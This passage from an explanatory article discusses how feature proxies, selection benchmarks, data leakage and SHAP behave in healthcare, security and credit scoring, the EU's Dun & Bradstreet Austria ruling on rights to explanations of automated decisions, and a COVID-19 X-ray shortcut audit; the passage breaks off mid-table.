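Redundancy also explains why deleting the race column cannot make a model blind to race. Verdinelli and Wasserman observe that dropping a feature does not reduce accuracy if it is perfectly correlated with another. The retrained model can make the same predictions from the feature that remains. In the blood test example, the two copies left after deleting one still have a combined value of 0.5, so each copy's share rises from 0.167 to 0.25.

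A proxy does not have to be perfect. For example, a lender's records might show that 90% of one racial group and 70% of another, equally large group repaid their loans. Postcode matches race for 90% of each group and is related to repayment only through race. A model that uses race gives the groups scores of 0.90 and 0.70, a gap of 0.20.

The lender now deletes race and retrains. In the postcode where the first group predominates, 88% of borrowers repaid, and in the other postcode 72% did, so the model now gives borrowers a score of 0.88 or 0.72 depending on their postcode. The average score is 0.864 for the first group and 0.736 for the second. This gap of 0.128 is nearly two thirds of the original 0.20. If the lender adds surname or school and these identify race more exactly, the gap moves back toward 0.20.

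Before race was deleted, postcode, like Z, had a positive Shapley value even though it added nothing to a model that already had race. After the deletion, that value doubled because postcode no longer shared the credit with race. A SHAP report on the new model has no entry for race, since race is not an input, and shows postcode as an ordinary useful predictor. Selecting features by predictive value will tend to keep postcode precisely because it stands in for race.

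A low Shapley value for race while it is still in the model is not reassuring either. If postcode, surname and school carry the same information, they lower its value just as the copies lowered the blood test's. A better check is to try to predict race from all the remaining features together, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. If the prediction succeeds, the model still has access to the information. The lender can begin to assess whether the model uses it by comparing the two groups' scores.

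## How selected features perform in benchmarks and safety-relevant uses

Invented examples, such as the blood test stored three times, show that a feature ranking can fail, but not how often rankings fail on real data. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest general comparison so far. It tested 15 selection methods, including random choice, on 71 real datasets, on subjects including heart disease, loan defaults, company bankruptcies and Android malware.

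Each method had to pick exactly *k* features, at five values of *k*. With 60 candidate features, the values were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the smallest matches the hospital team with room for ten features. For datasets with more than 100 features, the values of *k* were smaller relative to the total number of features. For example, they ranged from 5 to about 2,600 for a cancer dataset with 12,600 gene measurements.

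Schäfer and colleagues then trained five models on each set of selected features: a linear model, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks, one of them pretrained for tables. Each selection run had a one-hour limit. If a method ran out of time, they usually made up the required number with features picked at random.

### Measuring stability and validity

Two of the benchmark's four criteria are predictive performance, which is how much a selection reduces the models' error compared with a random selection of the same size, and runtime, which is how long the selection takes.

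Stability is whether a method picks the same features when the data change slightly. To test it, Schäfer and colleagues made 25 bootstrap samples of each dataset, which are new datasets of the same size drawn at random from the original rows, with repeats allowed. They ran each method on all 25 and compared the selections. For a fixed *k* out of *p* features, the stability score comes to

$$\frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p}$$

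where *r* is the average number of features that two selections share and *k²/p* is the number they would share by chance. Two random sets of ten from 60 share 1.7 features on average, which scores 0. Identical sets score 1, and sets that share seven features score 0.64.

Validity is whether a method avoids irrelevant features. Nobody knows exactly which features matter in real data, so Schäfer and colleagues added columns of random numbers, which are certainly irrelevant. They tested half as many random columns as original features, three quarters as many, and an equal number. The validity score is the share of selected features that come from the original data.

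### Results by method

| Method | Basis for choosing features | Error reduction vs random | Seconds per 1,000 features | Stability | Validity, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest importance | Use in a forest's splits | 26.2% | 45 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | Information each feature alone gives about the outcome | 23.8% | 51 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| CART | Use in one decision tree's splits | 23.8% | 16 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
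| F-test | How well each feature alone separates the outcomes | 22.8% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Elastic net | Coefficients of a penalised linear model | 21.9% | 2,401 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| mRMR | Information about the outcome, minus overlap with features already chosen | 21.7% | 57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Markov blanket | Removal of features that their closest correlates make redundant | 21.2% | 21 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
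| Lasso | Coefficients of a linear model that sets many to zero | 20.9% | 2,371 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Gain ratio | Mutual information, adjusted for features with many values | 19.5% | 14 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| ReliefF | Differences between similar cases with different outcomes | 18.6% | 24,443 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Forward selection | Adding one feature at a time | 18.2% | 27,903 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| LOCO | Loss of accuracy when one feature is left out | 13.0% | 6,305 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
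| Backward elimination | Removing one feature at a time | 11.4% | 27,019 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Random choice | None | 0% | 0.006 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Laplacian score | Similarity of values among neighbouring cases, ignoring the outcome | −18.6% | 5 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The F-test is an old, simple statistic that looks at one feature at a time and needs no trained model. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it compares the gap between the two groups' averages with the variation inside each group. Yet it ranked first on stability and validity and fourth on error reduction, and it took less than a second per 1,000 features. Schäfer and colleagues recommend it when people need to interpret the selected features, and a tree-based method when only predictive performance matters.

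Random forest importance was the most accurate method, but its lead over the F-test was not statistically significant. Based on the two methods' ratings, random forest importance would beat the F-test in about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. At the tightest limits on the number of features, which averaged about five, the methods that beat random choice did not differ significantly in accuracy.

For a hospital choosing ten features from 60, a stability of 0.68 would mean that two selections share about seven features. Two selections made with random forest importance would share about six, and two made with LOCO about three. A team using LOCO might therefore publish "the ten key risk factors" and get a mostly different list from a slightly different set of patients.

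But stability and validity do not guarantee useful features. The Laplacian score was nearly as stable as the F-test and rejected noise well, but the features it selected predicted worse than randomly chosen ones. The validity test also cannot detect redundancy. A noisy second reading of the same measurement counts as valid because it comes from the original data. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the Markov blanket method scored below random choice on validity because it removes redundant features, which are common in real data.

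This qualifies the F-test's top result in the benchmark, because a method that scores features one at a time will keep near-copies of a good feature. The benchmark's software deleted exact copies before selection, so those could not affect the results. The F-test would also miss two features that predict the outcome only in combination.

Schäfer and colleagues excluded datasets whose rows depend on time or belong to groups. Hospital and network records often have these properties, so the benchmark results may not reliably predict performance on them.

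### Why SHAP was left out

Schäfer and colleagues excluded SHAP from the 15 methods for two reasons given in the appendix. Only one of the 33 surveys and benchmarks they reviewed mentions it, when the minimum was three, and they class it as a variation of another method. The exclusion is not evidence of how well SHAP works. Nineteen of the 33 works appeared before 2017, when Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, so they could not have mentioned it.

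Of the methods in the table, random forest importance is the most similar to ranking features by average SHAP values. Both start from a model trained on all the features and rank each feature by how the model uses it. Forest importance adds up how well the splits on a feature sort the outcomes, while average SHAP values measure how far the feature moves the predictions. On the same forest, the two rankings will often be similar, so a SHAP ranking would probably also beat random choice by a wide margin. It might also select many noise features, because SHAP gives weight to any feature the forest relies on, including noise. With equal numbers of real and noise features, a third of the features selected by forest importance were noise, compared with 15% for the F-test.

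LOCO's poor result is weaker evidence about SHAP because the two methods treat correlated features differently. LOCO also exceeded the time limit in 23.5% of runs, so the benchmark does not show how much of the poor result is due to the method itself and how much to the time limit. A Shapley ranking that retrained the model for many sets of features would take even longer.

### A Shapley ranking against permutation importance

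*Strategic Inputs* (Zhao, Liu and Parilina, 2025) compares ShapG, a Shapley-based method, with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model predicts. ShapG saves time by considering only a small group of related features for each feature. It divides predictive performance among the features, which should suit selection better than dividing the model's output.

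Researchers retrained four neural network models on ten datasets, keeping only the top 80% of features as ranked by each feature-importance method. On the five classification datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5% with ShapG and 3.7% with permutation importance. On the five regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity such as a house price, explained variance fell by 9.0% with ShapG and only 1.4% with permutation importance. For the simplest network, it fell from 0.633 to 0.587 with ShapG and to 0.626 with permutation importance.

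The more elaborate method had almost no advantage on classification and did clearly worse on regression. This may be due to ShapG's approximations rather than to Shapley values themselves, because Zhao and colleagues did not test an exact calculation. They also tried only one cut-off, keeping four fifths of the features, which is much less demanding than keeping ten of 60.

### How selecting on test data inflates results

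A reported accuracy is trustworthy only if the test cases played no part in choosing the features. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half of whom died, and 1,000 candidate features that are all coin flips. A typical feature will match the outcome for 50 patients, but the best of the 1,000 will match it for about 66. If the team chooses that feature using all 100 patients and then sets 20 aside as a test, it will match the outcome for about 13 of the 20, a measured accuracy of about 66%, even though its accuracy on new patients is 50%. If the team had set the 20 aside before choosing, the chosen feature would have matched the outcome for about ten of them.

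This fault is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model. It can also affect cross-validation, which might split the data into five parts and, for each part, train a model on the other four and test it on that one. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) explains that each round needs its own feature selection, so the selected features may differ between rounds. The average score then estimates how well the whole procedure works, and the team can run the selection once more on all the data to get its final list.

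*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) warns that this bias can be severe, especially in small medical datasets, where a few cases can change the result substantially. Two studies measure how much this bias inflates AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

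Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added at least 150 noise features to each of eight datasets and selected up to 25 features with the F-test. Selecting features before splitting the data into training and test sets raised AUC by an average of 0.019. The increase was about 0.025 for logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models, but 0.007 for random forests, perhaps because forests can ignore many irrelevant features. The F-test has a good record in benchmarks, but it can still inflate AUC if test data are used to select features.

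*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 datasets without adding noise. Leaky feature selection made almost no difference in datasets of ordinary size, but it raised AUC by 0.018 on average in 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. Picking the best of several model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC more, by 0.040 on average, and did so in 92% of datasets. A team that tries several values of *k* and reports the best test score is doing much the same thing.

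### Intensive care

In *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model for intensive care patients with sepsis and heart muscle injury. They ranked 31 candidate features by permutation importance in a random forest, added them in that order, and then dropped any whose removal barely changed the AUC, which left eight features. They used SHAP only to explain the finished model, not to select features.

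| Test | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, 1,226 patients | 31 | 0.819 |
| Cross-validation, 1,226 patients | 8 | 0.810 |
| Earlier database from the same US hospital, 962 patients | 8 | 0.819 |
| Hospital in Nanjing, 280 patients | 8 | 0.758 |

Dropping 23 features lowered the score by 0.009. However, Wang and colleagues selected features using all 1,226 patients, including those who later served as test cases in cross-validation, and they acknowledge that this may make the internal figures too high. The effect is probably small, because 31 features for 1,226 patients is about one feature per 40 patients, well below the ratio at which Roth found noticeable inflation.

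Data from the outside patients did not affect which features were selected, but it helped determine which of eight algorithms became the final model, so the outside AUCs may also be slightly high. In Roth's experiments, picking the best from a set of algorithms added 0.013 on average, and chance has a larger effect with only 280 patients.

Nanjing is the more demanding test because the other outside database comes from the same hospital as the development data. A model with all 31 features might have declined just as much in a new hospital, so the lower AUC in Nanjing does not prove that the team removed too many. Prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, may help explain the drop. SHAP ranks it among the major contributors, and its values were among those that differed most between Nanjing and the development data.

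Other intensive care studies have used SHAP to select features. *Explainable machine learning models for mortality prediction in patients with sepsis* kept 39 features that accounted for 80% of the total SHAP value. Two near the top were prothrombin time and the international normalised ratio, which is a real case of the duplicated blood test because laboratories calculate the ratio from prothrombin time. The duplicate did little harm among 39 features, but in a set of ten it would have displaced another measurement. The 80% rule does not guarantee accuracy, because it only limits how much of the model's output the discarded features explained.

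*Machine learning-based prediction of intensive care unit admission in COVID-19 patients* compared nine selection methods and chose SHAP's features because they gave the best balance between accuracy and a short list. This is evidence for SHAP, but the best of nine scores is likely to be too high unless the team confirms it on new patients.

### Intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems look for attacks in network traffic, and they run faster with fewer features. *A Lightweight IDS for Early APT Detection* (2025) concerns advanced persistent threats, in which attackers stay hidden in a network for a long time. It added features in order of their average SHAP values and stopped at four of 77. The resulting model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, was 98%. An earlier study on the same dataset had reached 80% with 49 features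 chosen without a model.

Scoring so high with only four of 77 features is impressive, but it could also mean that the dataset contains a few giveaway features that another network would lack. Only a test on traffic from a different network could show whether that is the case, much as the sepsis model was tested on the Nanjing patients.

*Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain* (2025) reports that SHAP selection beat several simpler methods, including ANOVA (the F-test), on every metric. This seems to conflict with the F-test's strong result in the benchmark, but that result is an average over 71 datasets, which allows for exceptions. The final model used 12 features and had 100% accuracy but caught only 93% of attacks. Both figures can be correct if attacks are rare and the accuracy is rounded, so accuracy is a poor measure of safety here.

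SHAP can also correct another method's ranking. *A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles* (2025) first ranked features with Boruta, which compares each feature with shuffled copies, and needed the top 45 to classify one group of attacks with 100% accuracy. SHAP values for the individual attacks then led to a smaller set, the top 17 features plus the one ranked 45th. Any cut-off above 45th place would have dropped a feature that mattered for those attacks.

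Some systems described as using SHAP give it little influence over which features are selected. *Explainable Hybrid Feature Selection for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Medical Things* (2026) combines SHAP with a model's built-in importance scores to protect networks of medical devices. Its formula keeps the features that both methods select and 95% of those that only the built-in scores select, but none that only SHAP selects. In the example given, 20 features become 19, so SHAP can change little. The developers chose 95% because it balanced a shorter list against detection performance in preliminary experiments, and they used one train/test split for all results. If the preliminary experiments included the test data, the final scores are too high.

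A random split can also leak information when records depend on each other. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to only 30 independent cases for a model meant to work on new people. Network records from the same attack could create the same problem if some are in the training data and others in the test data. Keeping all the records from one attack, or one patient, on the same side of the split avoids this.

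### Industrial monitoring

Engineers know much of the physics of machines, so they can check a model's explanations against it, which is harder to do in medicine or network security. In *Bridging the Gap*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Amin (2026) applies SHAP to models that monitor turbines and pumps. For a model that predicts wear in a pump's thrust bearing, Amin compares the SHAP explanations with categories derived from the pump affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power.

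If a feature ranking contradicts a physical law, engineers have a reason to investigate before they remove a sensor. Agreement with the law is weaker evidence, because a physically sensible feature may still be redundant. The engineers would still need to retrain the model without the sensor and test it on a pump they did not use to select features.

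## The Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment and European duties to explain

Developers decide how to explain a model while they are building it. Once the model helps decide who gets a loan or a phone contract in the European Union, the people it assesses can also demand an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the leading case on how much explanation they can demand, began with a €10-a-month phone contract.

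### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the court documents, because she had been judged not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores, had carried out the assessment. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the score. The legal basis was Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

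The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment recounts that the company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK any more. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data counted equally towards her score. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so because it thought the company had already explained enough. CK challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court.

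The Vienna court needed to know exactly what the company had to hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as in an age band

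The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In 2022 the Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Vienna court asked how detailed "meaningful information" has to be, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets.

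### Who makes the decision: the SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice suspended CK's case until it had decided one about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates a score and that the bank decides. The duty to explain the score would then fall on the bank, which could not fulfil it because only the agency would know how the score was calculated.

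The Court closed this gap on 7 December 2023, announcing in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that scoring is lawful only under certain conditions. The central point, according to the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, is that an agency that produces a score automatically is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although the phone operator had turned her away.

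### What the company must explain

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains such a right, because its binding articles mention only "information" and the word "explanation" appears in a recital, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation.

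The judges compared the translations of "meaningful" and treated their different meanings as complementary. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian relevant and the Spanish significant, while the English and German words can also mean intelligible. The judges also looked at the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows. A person who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot do either effectively.

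The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. So part of the expert's list would not be enough on its own, since CK could have received the formula and still not known why she lost the contract.

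The test in the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is whether people can understand which personal data the company used and how. The release adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it.

The Court held that a company that believes its answer contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a competent court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

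Before the 2025 judgment, rulings in Amsterdam and Austria required only the aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases, according to Górski (2026) in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. Such weights can mislead the individual. Income might carry half the weight in general, for example, while one applicant's credit history decided the outcome. The 2025 judgment covers the result in the person's own case, so aggregate weights alone now look insufficient. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weighting behind the 85.96% score of a consumer who had been refused a €5,000 loan.

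### Three rights to an explanation

Two newer laws also give individuals a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers loans.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
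| Who may ask | The person whose data the company processes | A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A consumer whose creditworthiness the lender assesses |
| Who must answer | Whoever controls the processing, including a credit agency | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
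| What content | The logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision |
| Start date | May 2018 | August 2026 in the original timetable | November 2026 |

The differences matter most when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer reads a computer's score, thinks about it and refuses the loan. The bank may argue that this was not a solely automated decision, and the SCHUFA ruling helps the applicant only if the officer relied heavily on the score. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the applicant does not need to prove such reliance, because it is enough that the assessment involved automated processing. Górski considers the directive much clearer than the GDPR on this point.

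The credit directive does not help a job applicant. If an employer's software ranks the candidates and a manager then rejects the lowest-ranked, Article 86 may be the only one of the three provisions that clearly applies. CK's case would probably still depend on the GDPR, because a phone contract with monthly payments is not ordinarily a credit agreement.

Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, and Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans. But Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that the other right exists, so it may still apply in some cases. For example, a self-employed person borrowing for a business is not a consumer, and would have no GDPR claim if a loan officer had genuinely made the decision.

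EU countries had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 and most requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refused borrower can rely on the GDPR and the credit directive regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

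### What regulators and auditors can demand

The three rights give one person an explanation of one decision, but they do not give anyone the documents needed to audit a model. If the formula gave women lower scores on average, CK's explanation could be accurate and still not reveal it.

The AI Act requires the provider, or developer, of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation (Article 11) and give the organisations that use the system enough information to interpret its output (Article 13). It also requires human oversight (Article 14). Górski sets Articles 13 and 14 aside when discussing consumers, because they govern the relationship between the developer of a system and the organisation using it. Regulators can also obtain the source code under Article 74(13). The GDPR similarly entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their tasks.

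An explanation method may suit one of these duties but not another. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) matches properties of explanation methods, drawn from the research literature, against the Act's requirements and ranks the methods by their potential for legal compliance. It distinguishes between methods that extract information from a model and methods that present that information to the people who need it. A regulator with access to the model can run SHAP on thousands of applicants and compare groups, and has little need for the polished letter that an applicant needs to understand a decision.

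The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, last issued in 2024, defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. It separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and controllers need during a flight. A long SHAP list might help an investigator after an accident, but it would distract a pilot who may have only seconds to act. The guidance is not binding, though the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications in November 2025.

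### One refusal, explained twice

Would a SHAP list or a counterfactual have satisfied the Court? Suppose a lender scores applicants with a simple formula. Each missed payment in the past two years costs 8 points. Each year at the current address adds 1 point, each year of age 0.2, and each €100 of monthly income 1. The average applicant scores 70 and the pass mark is 60. One applicant scores 52, and the lender refuses the loan. The SHAP list is:

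| Feature | Applicant | Average | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −12 |
| Years at address | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Age | 24 | 44 | −4 |
| Monthly income | €2,500 | €2,000 | +5 |

The list shows which personal data the lender used and whether each item raised or lowered the score, so it is much better than telling the applicant that several factors counted equally. But few people would guess that "−12" is the difference from an average applicant. The list also omits the pass mark, and the applicant cannot work out from it how a different record would have changed the result. For example, one fewer missed payment would raise the score by 8 points, not 12 or 6.

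The choice between interventional and conditional removal also has legal consequences here. Conditional removal can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses, so a lender that relied on it might give a false answer about which data it had used. Interventional removal is safer for this purpose.

A lender could give the applicant a counterfactual such as "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have received the loan." This is short and easy to understand, and it shows how a variation in the data would have changed the result. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, considers such information a good way to comply with the judgment. Langenbucher also suggests in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* that counterfactuals might fit the Court's approach.

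But a counterfactual alone leaves out most of the data. This applicant would never learn that the lender had counted age and address. The lender would also have approved the loan if the applicant had lived at the address for nine years, earned €3,300 or been 64, and it can disclose whichever of these is least embarrassing. All four statements are true, but only the one about age reveals that an older person with the same finances would have received the loan.

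Neither explanation alone seems enough. An answer that combines them would have a good chance of satisfying the Court. It would list the data used and their sources, describe the main effects in words, and give the pass mark and several counterfactuals. This is a prediction, because the Court did not endorse any method. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars judged technical explanations against the GDPR, but the study could not establish that any single method was compliant. The scholars' opinion of an explanation depended closely on whether it helped people exercise their rights.

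### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that popular explanation methods do not give people adequate grounds to do so. They judge a loan decision by the lender's own standard. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that applicants with features *x* repay, *p̂(x)* the model's estimate and *τ* the lender's threshold. The decision is wrong if *p(x)* and *p̂(x)* lie on opposite sides of *τ*.

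A counterfactual compares the applicant with a nearby point *x′*, where the model decides differently. If the two cases are so similar that they clearly deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about *x′*, in which case the lender should have refused both.

LIME has a similar limit. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which looks absurd. If the linear approximation is good enough, some of the model's estimates near the applicant must be inaccurate. The estimate for this applicant could still be right, or wrong by too little to change the decision. The same limit applies to Anchors, which finds a short rule under which the model's decision almost never changes. Even if the applicant's intuitions are correct in all three cases, Freiesleben and colleagues prove only that there is an error somewhere in the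 neighbourhood, and most models have errors somewhere.

They propose three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. The simplest shows a mistake in the data. If one of the two missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, the corrected score is 60, and the lender should grant the loan under its own rule unless it doubts its model.

An applicant can also contest a decision with relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as proof that the payments were late because of a hospital stay. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and negotiate with the lender.

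The most technical kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random starting point. Suppose a lender trains 100 models with different choices, all about equally accurate, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if acceptance is correct, 70% are. So a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

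$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{accept}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

This is a good reason for a human to look at the case again, but it is weaker than it first appears. The 30% is the chance that a randomly drawn model errs, before anyone knows which decision it made, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refused are right, including the lender's.

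The best reply to Freiesleben and colleagues is that an explanation can be useful without being sufficient. An applicant may have a dozen entries in a credit file and no time to check them all. The counterfactual about missed payments shows that an error in that entry would have changed the outcome, so it is the first one to check. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error in the neighbourhood can be a starting point for contesting a decision. They also want people to be able to test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model, so that, in effect, the applicant rather than the lender would choose the counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which is similarly pessimistic about ordinary counterfactuals, proposes much the same remedy.

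Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to much of this evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover new evidence, and under Recital 71 companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. They concede that training many models is expensive and that letting applicants query a model might expose trade secrets. They reply that a company that cannot support a real challenge perhaps should not automate the decision. The case for data correction and test queries is strong, since the Court mentioned variations in the data, but a right to learn what results rival models would have given goes well beyond the judgment.

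### Explanation or justification?

Górski objects to technical explanations more broadly. We expect a judge to give reasons that connect the facts with the law, not to report which neurons fired during the trial, and Górski thinks a refused borrower should get the same kind of reasons. A bank that relies on a credit agency should not simply say that the agency decided, just as a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided.

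Górski draws on the distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it. SHAP and LIME describe how a model reaches its conclusion, and their main users are developers looking for faults. In earlier experiments, lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which such methods had highlighted passages. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful.

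The loan example supports this criticism. The SHAP list shows that a short stay at one address took 7 points off the applicant's score, but not why the lender thinks address history should matter. The Consumer Credit Directive limits credit assessments to relevant and accurate information on the consumer's finances and economic circumstances. An applicant might therefore argue that the lender should not have counted address history, and the lender could answer that argument only by justifying its use.

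A justification can be persuasive but false. For example, a lender could write a reasonable letter about missed payments when the decision was actually based on the applicant's address. The Court required an account of what the company "actually applied", so someone has to check the letter against the model to know whether it meets that standard. Górski's position allows for this check, since technical methods can uncover how the system works before a person presents the findings in a usable form. Górski also suggests that language models might draft the justifications, but warns that they can invent facts. The better reading of the criticism is therefore that a technical explanation should support, rather than replace, the reasons given to the applicant.

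*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) addresses the same problem more constructively, by proposing to add a card to an explanation that connects the algorithm's output to the real situation, backed by mathematical guarantees. It develops one card for counterfactuals in loan decisions and another for SHAP in medical diagnosis, and argues that the cards could help companies comply with the AI Act.

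### Is the explanation correct?

Everything above assumes that the explanation describes the model accurately. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company managers. They found that each area requires explanations to have different properties and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The main shortcomings are insufficient correctness (fidelity) and a lack of reliable confidence estimates for explanations.

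These weaknesses are serious under the 2025 judgment because even a clear explanation, if inaccurate, does not describe the procedure actually applied. A company that uses KernelSHAP on a complex model gives the applicant only an estimate, and the applicant cannot tell how large the error is.

The size of this problem depends on the model. In the loan example, the SHAP values are exact because the formula is a simple sum, and anyone with the formula can recalculate them. TreeSHAP values are exact too, although the lender must still say which kind of removal it used. Górski notes that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. A lender that uses a more complex model could measure and disclose the error of its explanations. It could also check every counterfactual before sending it, by entering the changed data into the model and confirming that the decision changes.

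## Medical imaging models with hidden shortcuts

The lender in the loan example could check an explanation against a formula with four named features. A chest X-ray classifier's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually. Its explanation is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions with the most effect on the prediction. An auditor then has to work out from those regions what the model was using. If the model relies on a shortcut, the auditor hopes to see it highlighted, but how often that happens depends heavily on what the auditor already suspects.

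### COVID-19 classifiers that learned where an X-ray came from

In 2020, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021).

The researchers had reason to suspect a shortcut before they computed any explanation. The model's developers had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so every systematic difference between the collections also separated positive from negative cases. A model could score nearly perfectly just by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

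The developers had mostly published instructions for building their models and not the models themselves. The auditors therefore built their own versions, hundreds of them according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They used two datasets. Dataset I copied the published approach, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Dataset II was supposed to be cleaner, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on new X-rays from its own dataset and on X-rays from the other one:

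| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
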